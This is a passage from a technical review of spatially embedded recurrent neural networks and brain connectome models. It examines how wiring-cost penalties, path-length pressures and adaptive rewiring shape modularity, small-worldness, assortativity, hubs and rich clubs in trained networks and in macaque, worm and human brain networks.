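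### Space without a distance cost

Distance has a function in these networks, so researchers can place units in space without penalizing long connections. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* compares three groups, each with 20 networks at every penalty strength. The first group learned its delays separately and the second learned positions, both with an L1 penalty. The third learned positions with a penalty on weight times distance. The table shows how the groups differed as the penalty increased.

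| Measure | Separate delays, L1 | Learned positions, L1 | Learned positions, distance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Rose, but peaked before the strongest penalty | Rose, but peaked before the strongest penalty | Rose throughout |
| Clustering | Rose quickly | Rose quickly to particularly high values | Rose less |
| Wiring efficiency | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Weight entropy | Rose at strong penalties | Rose at strong penalties | Lowest |

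Wiring efficiency compares a network's total wiring cost with the lowest and highest costs possible for the same weights and lengths:

efficiency = 1 − (cost − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For example, suppose three connections have weights of 1, 2 and 3 and lengths of 1, 2 and 3. The cost is lowest, at 10, if the strongest connection is the shortest and the weakest is the longest. It is highest, at 14, if the order is reversed. A network with a cost of 11 has an efficiency of 0.75, and random pairings of weights and lengths average 0.5.

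Placing the units in space was therefore enough to make the wiring more efficient and raise clustering, but modularity kept rising only with the distance cost. The third group's low entropy also agrees with Sheeran and colleagues' result for distance without communicability, although here the units move.

The results at the strongest penalty need some caution. At that penalty, the networks in the first two groups no longer used their recurrent connections, and the researchers could remove all of these connections without reducing accuracy. The modularity of unused connections means little, so the intermediate penalties give a better comparison. In the third group, self-connections again had no penalty. If they remained while the other connections weakened, they could have contributed to the high modularity, high efficiency and low entropy.

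The researchers argue that if units could move and distance were only a cost, the units would probably all gather at the centre and the modules would disappear. They think the usefulness of long delays prevents this. But they applied the distance cost only to the weights and left it out of the rule that moves the units, so it never pulled the units together. Wołczyk and colleagues, whose penalty did act on positions, had to add a second penalty to keep units apart. Including the distance cost in the movement rule would test whether useful delays are enough to keep the units apart.

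Learned positions also affected where functions were located. Even without a distance cost, input channels for similar sound frequencies tended to connect to units in the same area. In *Growing Brains*, however, functional patches formed only with a distance penalty, because nothing else in that network depended on position. Timing demands can evidently produce some of the same spatial organization as a wiring cost.

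In the networks trained with no penalty, removing up to 30% of the connections, starting with the longest, reduced accuracy less when the units had learned positions than when the delays were separate. This suggests that the spatial networks relied more on local connections. Modularity and clustering also rose more in the spatial networks as the long connections were removed, but some of that rise comes from geometry. If every unit on a plane connects to every other, removing the longest connections leaves each unit linked mainly to its neighbours, whatever the network has learned. Removing the longest connections between units at random positions would show how much of the rise to expect from this effect.

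### Modularity, small-worldness and hubs

Across the studies, a penalty involving distance shifts weight towards short connections and usually makes networks more modular, whether the units are rate or spiking, fixed or moving. The main exception is Aslan and Nitschke's networks of 50 units, where modularity initially fell as the penalty increased.

There is less agreement on small-worldness, partly because the definitions differ. Aslan and Nitschke call a network a small world if σ is above 1. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* also requires the average path to be about as long as in a random network. Its penalised networks did not count as small worlds because their weighted paths were shorter than those in the random versions. These penalised networks would pass the simpler test, since high clustering and short paths both raise σ. Sheeran and colleagues did not measure small-worldness.

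None of the three studies tested for hubs. Sheeran and colleagues measured modularity, entropy and eigenvalues. Aslan and Nitschke measured modularity, small-worldness, total weight and connection length, and the study of learned positions added clustering and wiring efficiency. These measures summarize a whole network or its connections, and none shows whether a few units are connected to far more units than the rest are. In the 2026 variants, Sharma and colleagues did not look for hubs, but Beyh and colleagues did and found a rich club.

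Sheeran and colleagues' four groups of networks differ only in the penalty, so they would be well suited to testing what causes any hubs in seRNNs. The communicability factor can lower the penalty on links to hubs, so if it is responsible, hubs should be rarer in the networks whose penalty uses only distance. If hubs were just as common in those networks, distance or the task would be a more likely cause, and the L1 networks could help to tell those two apart.

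## Recurrent networks laid out on measured mouse cortex

Zhang and colleagues took neuron positions from a worm and a sea squirt. Shakiba and colleagues took them from mouse cortex and also used the neurons' activity and wiring. Their data come from MICrONS, a survey of one mouse's visual cortex. Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films and moving patterns, then traced the wiring of the same tissue under an electron microscope. The survey includes the position, connections and activity of each of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons, which raise the activity of the neurons they connect to.

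Each network represented one imaged patch of cortex, with one unit per neuron. The main networks had 312 units, and two smaller patches gave networks of 160 and 70 units, so no single network had 12,000.

### Eleven combinations of three choices

The networks differ in their starting weights, the positions of their units and whether they use communicability. A random start has both positive and negative weights. For an activity-derived start, the researchers gave each pair of units a random positive number and multiplied it by two measures of how closely the two neurons' activity was related. A permuted version uses the same weights but no longer matches them to the units' positions.

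Units have either no position, a random position on a grid, or the position of a real neuron. Communicability is either unused, included as a factor in the penalty as in the original seRNN, or used in a separate term that pushes the network's distribution of communicability values towards that of the mouse's wiring. The measured wiring affects training only through this separate term.

Three options for each choice allow 27 combinations. Shakiba and colleagues trained eleven of them, 20 times each, on three tasks. Task 1 is the one-choice inference task from the 2023 study. In Task 2, the network picks the stronger of two noisy signals and holds the answer for 10 steps. In Task 3, it receives a signal to respond or not to respond and has to retain it over a delay. Chance is 50% on Tasks 2 and 3. The two signals in Task 2 are equally strong in a fifth of the listed conditions, so the best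 possible score is about 90% if all conditions are equally common.

| Starting weights | Positions | Communicability | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | None (L1 network) | 62.5% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Random | Grid | None | 62.8% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Random | Real | None | 78.7% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Random | Grid | Factor (ordinary seRNN) | 62.4% | about 50% | about 50% |
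| Random | Real | Factor | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| Random | Real | Matching | 75.8% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Activity-derived | Grid | Matching | 96.3% | 86.2% | 92.7% |
| Activity-derived | Real | Factor | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| Activity-derived | Real | Matching | 98.5% | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Permuted | Real | Factor | 95.0% | 86.6% | 95.1% |
| Permuted | Real | Matching | 96.3% | 84.7% | 95.1% |

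### Starting weights and real positions

The starting weights made the largest difference. All five variants with activity-derived or permuted weights learned all three tasks, while only one of the six with random starting weights learned Tasks 2 and 3. When the researchers allowed only positive recurrent weights, the first five still scored between 80% and 100%, while all six random-start variants fell to about chance.

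Part of the advantage may come from the size and scaling of the starting weights rather than from the mouse data. By a rough calculation, the activity-derived starting weights have about a fifteenth of the total weight of random ones, so training begins with a much smaller penalty. The researchers also scaled these weights so that the network's slowest pattern of activity fades by only 5% per step. About 60% of it remains after a 10-step delay, which is useful in tasks that require memory.

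But small positive weights are not enough. When Shakiba and colleagues replaced the activity-derived weights with random draws from the same distribution, accuracy on Tasks 2 and 3 dropped to about chance, but the permuted weights worked as well as the originals. Shuffling every weight individually would have been almost the same as drawing new ones, so the permutation probably moved whole neurons to new positions and kept the pattern of weights between them. If so, accuracy depends on that pattern but not on how it aligns with the neurons' positions.

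Most of the evidence that real positions help further comes from one comparison. The ordinary seRNN stayed at chance on Tasks 2 and 3, while the same network with real positions reached 81% and 94%. On Task 1 the difference was statistically significant but tiny, 62.4% against 62.8%. In networks with an activity-derived start and the matching term, real positions made no significant difference on any task.

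Even the clear gains on Tasks 2 and 3 may not come from the layout of the mouse's cortex. Because the network starts randomly and its inputs reach every unit, nothing ties a particular unit to a particular neuron, so the real positions only provide an irregular cloud of points. The researchers rescaled this cloud to run from 0 to 1 along each axis, but they do not say whether they rescaled the 12 × 13 × 2 grid. If they left the grid in whole steps, its distances and the penalty would both be roughly ten times as large. A random cloud of points at the same scale would be a better control than a grid.

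Beyh and colleagues ran a stricter test at the scale of brain regions. They retrained 200 networks with a scrambled layout that was as spatially smooth as the real one but no longer matched the cortex. These networks predicted human brain activity better than chance, but not as well as networks with the real layout. In their design, inputs and outputs go through particular regions, so it matters which unit has which position.

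### Modularity, small-worldness and assortativity

To measure structure, Shakiba and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of connections and ignored their sign and direction. Modularity (Q) was highest, at about 0.4 to 0.5, in the three variants that combined real positions with the communicability factor. Small-worldness (σ) was about 1.5 to 2.5 in these three and in the ordinary seRNN, but close to 1 in the variants with the matching term. In an earlier conference abstract on the project, *Anatomically and Functionally Constrained Bio-Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks Outperform Traditional RNN Models* (2025), Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues reported a Q of 0.56 to 0.59 and a σ of up to 4.3. The values therefore depend a good deal on the set-up.

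The study also measured degree assortativity, r, which is closer to a test for a core. It is the correlation, across all links, between the degrees of the units at the two ends of each link. r is positive if well-connected units link mostly to one another and negative if they link mostly to poorly connected units.

The seRNN with real positions and a random start was assortative on all three tasks, with an r of about 0.4 to 0.5. The ordinary seRNN was also assortative on Tasks 2 and 3. All five variants with activity-derived or permuted weights had negative values, and the rest were near zero. *Cortical Machinery as a Design Principle for RNNs* (Dehghani, 2026), a blog post about the study by one of its researchers, describes the positive cases as "hub-rich".

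### Why assortativity is not a test for a rich club

Assortativity is an average over every link, whereas a rich club concerns only the links among the best-connected units. *Generalized Rich-Club Ordering in Networks* (2018) notes that neither property implies the other.

Suppose 100 units form a ring, so each has two links. Separately, ten hubs each link to the same 20 other units, but not to one another. The hubs then have 20 links each, and their partners have ten. Over the whole network r is 0.39, because the ring units link only to other poorly connected units. But the rich-club coefficient of the ten hubs is 0, because none of them are linked to each other.

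Conversely, a network can have a rich club and negative assortativity. If ten hubs have 29 links each, linking them all to one another takes only nine links per hub. The other 20 can go to poorly connected units and pull r below zero. Colizza, Flammini and colleagues sketch such a network in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks* (2008).

Short links alone make a spatial network assortative, which is another reason for caution. Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Degree Correlations in Random Geometric Graphs*, scattered points at random and linked every pair closer than a fixed distance. A point in a crowded patch has many links, and so do its neighbours, because they are in the same patch. In large networks of this kind, r approaches the average share of a point's neighbourhood that it has in common with a linked neighbour, which is about 0.59 in two dimensions and 0.47 in three.

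That is within the range Shakiba and colleagues found with real positions, which are three-dimensional. Random geometric networks have no core and hardly any variation in degree beyond chance. They are still assortative if only some nearby pairs link, according to *Limiting Behavior of Degree-Degree Metrics under Local Convergence in Probability* (2026). A preference for short links could account for all of a trained network's assortativity, although a trained network is not a random geometric one. A regular grid has no crowded patches, but units near the edge have fewer close neighbours than those in the middle, which has a similar effect.

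Negative values are no better as evidence against a core. Kaufmann, Schaller and colleagues (2025), in *Assortativity in geometric and scale-free networks*, prove that r is negative in any network whose degrees are unequal enough, regardless of which units tend to link to each other. Shakiba and colleagues interpret the negative values as a sign of more distributed networks without densely interlinked hubs. But if some of the recorded neurons were active together with almost all the others, the activity-derived weights would link them strongly to one another as well as to the rest, producing interlinked hubs and a negative r.

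So a core may be more likely in the variants with negative assortativity, although it could come from the mouse's recorded activity rather than a wiring cost. Measuring degrees, participation and the rich-club coefficient before and after training would show whether a core exists and where it came from.

### Brain-like structure without good performance

The most assortative variant, the seRNN with real positions and a random start, learned Tasks 2 and 3. Shakiba and colleagues write that it performed poorly on both, but their results table gives accuracies of 81.2% and 93.9%. The smaller networks also learned these tasks, scoring 74.5% and 94.9% with 160 units and 88.5% and 94.8% with 70. This variant is therefore not an example of brain-like structure in a network that fails its task, which would have suggested that the task is unlikely to cause the structure.

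This variant did badly on Task 1. It scored 62.8%, almost the same as the L1 network's 62.5%, which corresponds to 10 of the task's 16 problems. A network that ignored the goal could solve eight. Yet r was as high on this task as on the two that the network learned.

The ordinary seRNN is a clearer case because it was small-world and assortative on Tasks 2 and 3, but its accuracy was about 50%.

This is probably because the penalty shrinks long connections fastest. The analysis always keeps the strongest 10% of connections, however weak they have become, and after enough shrinking these will mostly be short. Short connections produce clustering and assortativity whether or not the network uses them.

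Networks could also perform well without this structure. The variant with an activity-derived start, real positions and the matching term scored best on Tasks 1 and 2 and tied for best on Task 3, although its modularity was weak and its σ was close to 1.

These cases suggest that the penalty, not the task, produced the small-world structure and the assortativity. A failed network is an imperfect control, since training still changed its weights. The shuffled answers in the 2023 study are a more direct control. Another would be to compare successful and unsuccessful runs of the same variant. With 160 units, the seRNN with real positions averaged 76.6% on Task 1, probably because some runs solved the task and others got stuck near 62.5%. If both groups had the same Q, σ and r, success at the task could not explain the structure.

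### Networks of brain regions

The matching term comes from Rovný, Akarca and colleagues (2024), *Connectome-constrained spatially embedded recurrent neural networks*, a short conference paper by some of the researchers who developed the original seRNN. Their networks had 246 units, one for each region in a map of the human brain that includes structures below the cortex. The loss combined a plain wiring cost with the matching term, which compared the network's communicability values with those from one person's brain scan.

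This term is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. For two lists of equal length, the method sorts both and averages the differences between values of the same rank. The lists 1, 2, 6 and 2, 3, 4 differ by 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is 4/3. The term favours whatever mixture of high and low values the brain has, whereas the factor in the seRNN loss favours low communicability.

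The networks shown in the paper solved the one-choice task with 100% accuracy, and their communicability values moved towards the brain's during training. Rovný and colleagues also see similarities between the two tables of weights, but give no numerical comparison or measure of hubs. Only the distribution of communicability values is matched, so a network could have the right number of high values between the wrong pairs of regions. The researchers suggest matching other measures in the same way, including centrality. That could well produce hubs, but because they would be copied from the brain, they would not show that a wiring cost creates hubs.

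In *Cortically-Embedded RNNs for integration of cortex-wide neuroscience data*, Sevenster, Thrivikraman and colleagues (2025) made more use of the brain's layout. They placed units at the centres of macaque or human cortical areas and measured distance along the cortical surface. Inputs reached only the primary visual and touch areas, and the output came only from the frontal eye fields, which control eye movements. A single network learned up to 26 tasks, and many networks scored above 95%.

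In this design, signals have to cross the cortex and one network has to do many things, so a core is more useful than in the MICrONS networks. The networks that best matched real connectivity had two penalties, one on long connections and one on departures from each area's estimated number of dendritic spines, the sites where neurons receive excitatory connections. Connection strength fell exponentially with distance, as it does in brains, but only when the distance penalty used squared rather than absolute weights.

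In these networks, the higher cortical areas formed a strongly interconnected group. This group resembles a core, but Sevenster and colleagues did not test for a rich club, and the spine penalty may explain much of the pattern. The penalty pushes each area's total incoming weight towards its spine count, and spine counts rise from sensory to higher areas, so the penalty itself favours stronger input to the higher areas. Comparing networks trained with and without the spine penalty would show how much of the grouping the distance penalty and the tasks can produce on their own.

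## Wiring cost traded against path length in models of real brains

The structure of a trained network reflects both its wiring penalty and its task, so it is hard to tell which one produced a hub. Models of real brains can leave out the task. Researchers choose one or two criteria, use an algorithm to find the wiring that best meets them, and compare the result with an animal's nervous system.

Chen, Wang, Hilgetag and Zhou (2013), in *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs*, chose two pressures that work against each other, a wiring cost and a preference for short paths. They kept every node in its place and held the number of directed links constant. They then searched for the arrangement of links that minimises

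L = (1 − α) × Lg + α × Lp

Lp is the total length of the links, an unweighted wiring cost. Lg is the number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes, summed over all pairs. Only Lg counts at α = 0, and only Lp counts at α = 1. To put the two on a common scale, the researchers divided Lp by its value at α = 0 and Lg by its value at α = 1.

The researchers used simulated annealing because there are far too many arrangements to try them all. This method starts from a random network and repeatedly exchanges a few links. It keeps any change that lowers L, and early in the search it also keeps some that raise L, which helps it escape arrangements that no single exchange can improve. They ran the search 50 times for each α and counted a node as a hub if its degree was more than two standard deviations above the average.

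### A ring with one hub, several or none

The simplest network was a ring of 200 evenly spaced nodes with 2,000 directed links, an average of ten outgoing links per node. If the only goal is to minimise wiring length, each node links to its five nearest neighbours on either side. If adjacent nodes are one unit apart, each node's outgoing links total 2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 30 units, and the whole network uses 6,000. A signal can move at most five places per step, so it takes 20 steps to reach the opposite side of the ring and an average of about 10.5 to reach another node.

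Now suppose that one node links to all 199 others in both directions. This takes 398 links, and the other 1,602 can stay local. Every node can reach every other in two steps through the hub, and the average path falls to 1.95. No arrangement of 2,000 links can do better, because there are 39,800 ordered pairs of nodes and all but 2,000 of them need at least two steps. The wire, measured around the ring, rises to about 24,000 units. (Chen and colleagues used straight-line distances, which would make it about 20,000.)

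A second hub could not shorten the paths any further, but several hubs become useful when wire matters too. Suppose four hubs are evenly spaced around the ring, and each is linked to the other 49 nodes in its quarter and to the other three hubs. No path is longer than three steps, the average path is about 2.7 steps, and the total wire is about 10,000 units.

The table gives L for these three arrangements at three values of α. Lower is better.

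| Arrangement | Average path | Wire | L at α = 0.2 | L at α = 0.6 | L at α = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local links only | 10.5 | 6,000 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| One hub | 1.95 | 24,000 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Four linked hubs | 2.7 | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Of the three, the single hub is best when α is below about 0.33, and the local network is best when α is above about 0.95. The simulations gave similar boundaries. Chen and colleagues found one hub linked to every other node for α up to 0.3, and several smaller hubs between 0.4 and 0.9. As α increased, each hub's links covered a smaller stretch of the ring. When α was very close to 1, no hubs remained.

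In the four-hub example, the links between hubs shorten paths a lot for the wire they use. There are only 12 of them, with a total length of 800 units, but without them a signal would have to cross from quarter to quarter over local links, and the average path would be about 4.5 steps. A wiring cost and a preference for short paths can therefore favour a small core of interlinked hubs, at least in this example. The simulations do not show whether such a core forms, because the researchers counted hubs but did not measure how densely the hubs linked to one another.

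### Macaque cortex and the worm

The other two networks used the positions of 103 areas of macaque cortex, with 2,518 links, and of 276 neurons in *C. elegans*, with 2,902 links. The table shows the ranges of α that gave one hub or several. It also shows how much wire the networks used with no hubs (α = 1) and with one hub, as a share of the wire in the real animal.

| Network | One hub | Several hubs | Wire with no hubs | Wire with one hub |
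|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | α up to 0.8 | α from 0.8 to 0.96 | 53.5% | 55.2% |
| *C. elegans* | α up to 0.3 | α from 0.3 to 0.99 | 1.25% | 25.8% |

In both animals, as on the ring, minimizing wiring cost alone produced mostly local links and no hubs. A hub needs little extra wire in the macaque but much more in the worm, where most neurons are crowded into the head and a hub there also needs links to the tail.

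When only path length counted (α = 0), the worm's network had a single hub, but the macaque's looked random. The difference comes from link density. The macaque network has about 24% of its possible links. In a random network of that size and density, only about 0.2% of pairs would be more than two steps apart, so a hub could hardly shorten paths. The worm network has fewer than 4% of its possible links, and in a comparable random network most pairs would be more than two steps apart. Once the wiring cost makes most links local, a hub is useful in the macaque network too.

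Trained networks like the seRNN usually start with connections between all pairs of units, so every unit can reach every other in one step. Even if the task rewards short paths, that doesn't favor hubs until the penalty has made most of the connections too weak to matter.

### Modules from spatial clusters

The wiring cost also produced modules in the macaque network, mainly because the areas form two clusters in space and short links tend to stay within a cluster. At α = 0.9, modularity (Q) was 0.50, compared with 0.395 in the real macaque network and 0.08 in random networks. The real network's two modules matched the spatial clusters for 85% of areas.

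In the worm, minimizing wiring cost alone gave a modularity Q of only 0.154, slightly below the 0.175 of random networks. Nearly all the links formed one dense cluster in the crowded head, while the other neurons were connected with as few links as possible. At α = 0.6, Q rose to 0.56, above the real worm's 0.423. Chen and colleagues attribute this rise to long links from hubs in the head, which held the network together and left other links free to form modules in the body and tail.

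A network can also have a high Q without any clusters. If we cut the ring with only local links into eight arcs of 25 nodes, 12% of its links cross a boundary, so Q is 0.88 − 0.125, or about 0.75. The boundaries are arbitrary, since moving them all one place along gives the same value. Units on a regular grid have no spatial clusters either, so some of the modularity in trained networks such as seRNNs may reflect local connections rather than separate groups of units.

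Rubinov (2016), in *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, concludes that wiring cost does not adequately explain the modules in real brains. The study used constraint models, which generate networks that match chosen features of a real network and are otherwise random. Networks that matched both the modules and the hubs of a real brain also had rich clubs as a by-product. A rich club may therefore need no separate pressure to produce it, and could follow from whatever produces modules and hubs together. The usual test for a rich club can't detect this, because the shuffled networks it uses for comparison preserve only the degrees.

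### Near the real hubs, but short of long links

For most values of α, the single hub in the macaque model was the primary auditory area, because it is the closest to the geographical centre of the network, but this area has only two links in the real network. The model did better around α = 0.9, where several hubs formed near the centres of the two spatial clusters. V5/MT, a visual area that responds to motion, was a hub in 94% of the runs and is the largest hub in the real network. Area 46, in prefrontal cortex, was a hub in about 40% of the runs and has the most outgoing links of any area in the real network. Two other areas that were often hubs in the model are not hubs in the real network, and the model missed four of the real network's six hubs.

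The match in the worm was weaker. Its four real hubs are command interneurons, with 101 to 137 links each. The model's hubs were close to them in the head, but so are most of the worm's neurons. Only one of the four was ever a frequent hub in the model, and it appeared as one in just 24% of the runs.

The researchers also counted how many real links the model reproduced. By their measure, which takes absent links into account, the model recovered nearly 60% of the links in the macaque, compared with 44.5% for random networks with the same degrees. For the worm, the figures were just over 30% and 19%. The preference for short paths contributed little to the macaque result, since the model recovered 60.8% with the wiring cost alone.

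In both animals, the model had too few links between the spatial clusters and reproduced them less well than the random networks did. In the real macaque, V5/MT has 87 links to its own cluster and 25 to the other. Treating the clusters as modules gives it a participation coefficient of about 0.35 (the maximum for two modules is 0.5). The model can put a hub in the right place but still give it too few partners in the other cluster to act as a connector, and these missing links matter most for a connective core.

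The real networks also had more nodes with very many links, and their incoming and outgoing links were less evenly matched than in the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that other pressures must also shape real networks, and suggest robustness as one. If a network's only hub fails, its paths become much longer. In the networks with several regional hubs, a hub failure lengthened paths about as little as it did in the real networks.

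### The wire that real nervous systems could save

At the α that best matched the real modules and hubs, the macaque model used about 54% of the animal's wire and the worm model about 5%, with paths about as long as the real ones. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, had already shown that real nervous systems use more wire than they need. Moving the nodes while keeping all the links reduced the total wire by 32% for 95 macaque areas and by 48% for 277 worm neurons.

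Some of these rearrangements would be physically impossible. Swapping a large cortical area with a small one, for instance, would displace the areas around them. But even when swaps were limited to areas that differed in size by no more than 5%, they could still save 12.5% of the wiring. In the macaque, 29% of all possible swaps of two areas shortened the wiring, so the real layout's inefficiency was not limited to a few misplaced areas. A later study, *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* (Hayward, Huo and colleagues, 2023), found that the layout could be improved in all 280 people it examined.

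Kaiser and Hilgetag also did the reverse, keeping the nodes in place and using only the shortest possible links. This saved up to 90% of the wire but made paths significantly longer. They put wire length and path length each on a scale from 0, the lowest value their searches found, to 1, the highest. The real networks were about halfway for wire length but close to 0 for path length. Kaiser and Hilgetag infer that the benefit of fewer processing steps can outweigh the drawbacks of long links.

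Random networks also have short paths, scoring 0.011 for the macaque and 0.021 for the worm on the same scale, because almost any network with many long links does. Short paths in the real networks are therefore weak evidence that evolution selected for them, and they are not evidence of hubs, which random networks mostly lack. Real brains combine short paths with a strong bias toward short links, which is better evidence for a trade-off.

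### Regions that pay for their own links

Chen and colleagues optimised a whole network at once, which no single brain region could do. Fakhar, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Communication versus computation*, treated wiring as a game among 114 regions of human cortex. Each region tries to communicate well with all the others while using little wire. Its payoff is

Pᵢ = −α × Σⱼ (Ωᵢⱼ / Ω₀) − Σⱼ (Dᵢⱼ / D₀) Aᵢⱼ

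Here Dᵢⱼ is the straight-line distance between regions i and j, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if they are linked and 0 if not. The paper calls Ω communication efficiency, but because the formula subtracts it, Ω must be lower when signals pass easily. Ω₀ and D₀ put the two terms on comparable scales. In this formula α weights communication rather than wire, and the researchers tuned it so that the finished networks were as dense as real ones.

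The game begins with the regions linked in a ring and runs for 5,000 rounds. In each round, among 16 randomly chosen regions, every linked pair disconnects and every unlinked pair connects. The regions keep these changes only if their payoffs improve.

The outcome depends on how the model assumes signals travel. The researchers tested routing, in which signals take only the shortest path; diffusion, in which they wander at random; and propagation, in which they spread along parallel routes but longer routes count for less. A fourth version replaced communication with a homophilic rule. Diffusion and propagation produced the most brain-like networks on a measure that compares overall network structure. Routing produced well-placed shortcuts in a more random-looking network, and homophily produced dense clusters around regional hubs.

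The payoff seems to favour hubs less than an objective for the whole network would. A single link to a hub may bring a poorly connected region within two steps of a hundred others. The same link brings the hub closer only to that region and perhaps a few of its neighbours, yet the hub's payoff falls by the link's full length. In Chen and colleagues' model, by contrast, a link is worthwhile if its total benefit to all the nodes is large enough. The study of the game compared overall structure and did not test the links among hubs, so it is unclear whether the game produced a rich club.

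### The case for a third pressure

The optimised networks generally used less wire than real brains and communicated better. Fakhar and colleagues then ran all the networks as reservoirs, which are recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the output. They measured each network's memory capacity, or how well its output can reproduce a random input signal from some steps earlier. The real brain networks did best, followed by the networks optimised for propagation. Those optimised for routing or diffusion did markedly worse.

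The researchers, including Akarca and Duncan Astle, who worked on the seRNN, conclude that the brain's extra wire probably serves a third objective, computation, beyond low wiring cost and good communication. In an seRNN, the task adds a pressure of this kind.

The idea is reasonable, but the experiment does not establish it. It shows that brains depart from the best trade-off between two objectives and score well on a third measure. The departure could have other causes, such as robustness, the way brains grow, or errors in the scans. The extra memory could be a side effect, since the propagation networks did fairly well on memory even though their payoff did not reward it.

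The existing results do not clearly show that adding computation to the payoff would make the networks more like brains, as it should if computation is the third pressure. The networks optimised for diffusion had the most brain-like structure but were among the worst at memory, so either memory depends on features that the similarity measure misses or a brain-like structure does little to improve memory. The paper is a short conference abstract and gives no statistical tests of the differences.

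### Brain wiring in fixed recurrent networks

Fakhar and colleagues' memory result also conflicts with earlier work. They cite four studies as finding that recurrent networks with brain-derived wiring did no better than randomly wired ones, though the results were slightly more mixed. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the four, by Suárez and others, found that a human brain network had more memory than 1,000 rewired versions when its activity was at the boundary between stable and chaotic. Away from that boundary, the rewired networks did better unless the comparison also accounted for wiring cost. Another of the four, by Damicelli and others, found that brain-based networks performed as well as standard random reservoirs if their connections were random and varied enough.

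Part of the difficulty is that rewiring a brain network changes two things, which regions are linked and which links are strong. Bertamini and colleagues separate them by adding a third kind of network, which keeps the brain's links but reassigns their weights by the same rule as in the rewired networks. If s is the brain network's score, s̄ the average score with reassigned weights, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation for the rewired networks, then

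(s − μ) / σ = (s̄ − μ) / σ + (s − s̄) / σ

The first term on the right is the effect of the wiring, and the second is the effect of the placement of the weights. For example, if the brain network scores 76, the rewired networks average 70 with a standard deviation of 4, and networks with the brain's links but reassigned weights average 73, then the brain network's total advantage is 1.5 standard deviations, half from the wiring and half from the placement of the weights.

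In 200 adult brain networks of 83 regions, the average advantage on a prediction task was 0.98 standard deviations. Wiring accounted for 0.70 standard deviations, and weight placement for the remaining 28% of the advantage. With two other common rules for assigning weights, weight placement accounted for 56% and 75%. On a memory task, adult brain networks at first seemed to be 2.76 standard deviations worse than the rewired ones, but after the correction they were 0.30 better. Weights could also affect Fakhar and colleagues' comparison. In their model a link is either present or absent, and they do not explain in the abstract how they assigned weights for the memory test.

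These comparisons provide little evidence about hubs, because the rewired networks keep every region's number of links. Any advantage over them must come from how the regions are connected, not from having hubs. Bertamini and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, with small-world networks built by Watts and Strogatz's method that had the same numbers of nodes and links as the brain networks and matching weights. These performed as well as the brain networks or better. All nodes in such networks have similar numbers of links, so good performance did not depend on hubs in the usual sense. But the researchers matched the total weight at each node, so some nodes may still have had much stronger connections than others.

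*Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs* (Milisav, Luppi and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner example. The researchers built networks of 400 nodes in eight modules, then grouped the modules into larger ones while keeping the average number of links and the modularity the same. Each added level of grouping improved memory. Hubs can't explain the improvement, because every node had the same expected number of links and the weights were random. The researchers attribute it largely to closed loops of links, in which a signal can circulate. Rewiring that broke up the loops reduced memory, while randomised networks with the same small modules and as many loops did about as well as the hierarchical ones.

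Pressure for memory could therefore make a brain use more wire than the minimum without giving it a core. Memory capacity is also a narrow measure of what brains do. *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* used it to test networks based on human, macaque and mouse brains, but cautions that it is more abstract than the computation a living brain performs during cognitive tasks. In other tasks, the extra wire can appear to serve a different purpose. For image recognition, Correig-Fraga and colleagues regard the fruit fly's real wiring as a compromise that gives up some accuracy to save wire.

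These tests also cover little of what Shanahan's core is meant to do. In Milisav and colleagues' memory task, a signal enters one module and the output draws on all the others, so the signal has to spread through the network. This is a simple form of broadcast, and networks without hubs did it well. But there is only one signal, so nothing competes with it. When the same study gave the two halves of the network different tasks at the same time, success depended on keeping the signals apart rather than combining them.

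## Hubs and cores that form without a wiring penalty

In Chen and colleagues' models, a wiring cost alone produced no hubs. Hubs appeared only when the models also favored short paths. Other models form hubs without penalizing connection length. Some move connections to where signal traffic is heavy, some remove and regrow connections during training, and some let the network grow, which gives its older parts more time to collect connections. If these models work as reported, a wiring cost is not necessary for hubs, although it may still help to explain the hubs of real brains.

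### One step of adaptive rewiring

Adaptive rewiring is a model of brain development in which a network keeps changing its links to suit its own traffic. Jarman, Steur and colleagues (2017), in *Self-organisation of small-world networks by adaptive rewiring in response to graph diffusion*, used a version in which the nodes have no positions. They started with random networks and repeated one step thousands of times:

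1. Pick a node at random and let a signal spread from it along the links for a time τ.
2. Cut its link to the neighbour that exchanges the least signal with it.
3. Link it to the node that exchanges the most signal with it among those it has no link to.

The total number of links never changes. In a fixed share of the steps, p, both choices are random instead.

The amount of signal that two nodes exchange is an entry in the matrix

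h(τ) = e^(−τ) × exp(τA)

where A contains the links, each divided by the square root of the product of its two nodes' degrees, as in the seRNN's communicability. At τ = 1 the two measures therefore differ only by a constant factor. They have opposite effects, however. The seRNN penalty falls most heavily on links between units that communicate well, and those are the links that adaptive rewiring keeps.

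The time τ determines what kind of network develops. If τ is very short, most of the signal between two neighbours travels over their direct link, and a node exchanges less with a neighbour that has many other links. For neighbours with 4, 9 and 16 links, the amounts are proportional to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the node cuts its link to the best-connected one. A signal from a node without a direct link has to come through shared neighbours, so the new link usually closes a triangle. Repeated rewiring builds clusters and breaks up hubs.

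If τ is very long, the signal has spread through the whole network, and the amount at each node is proportional to the square root of its degree. The ratio for the same neighbours is now 2 to 3 to 4. The rewiring node cuts its link to the least connected neighbour and links to the best-connected node available. Well-connected nodes therefore gain more links, which is called preferential attachment.

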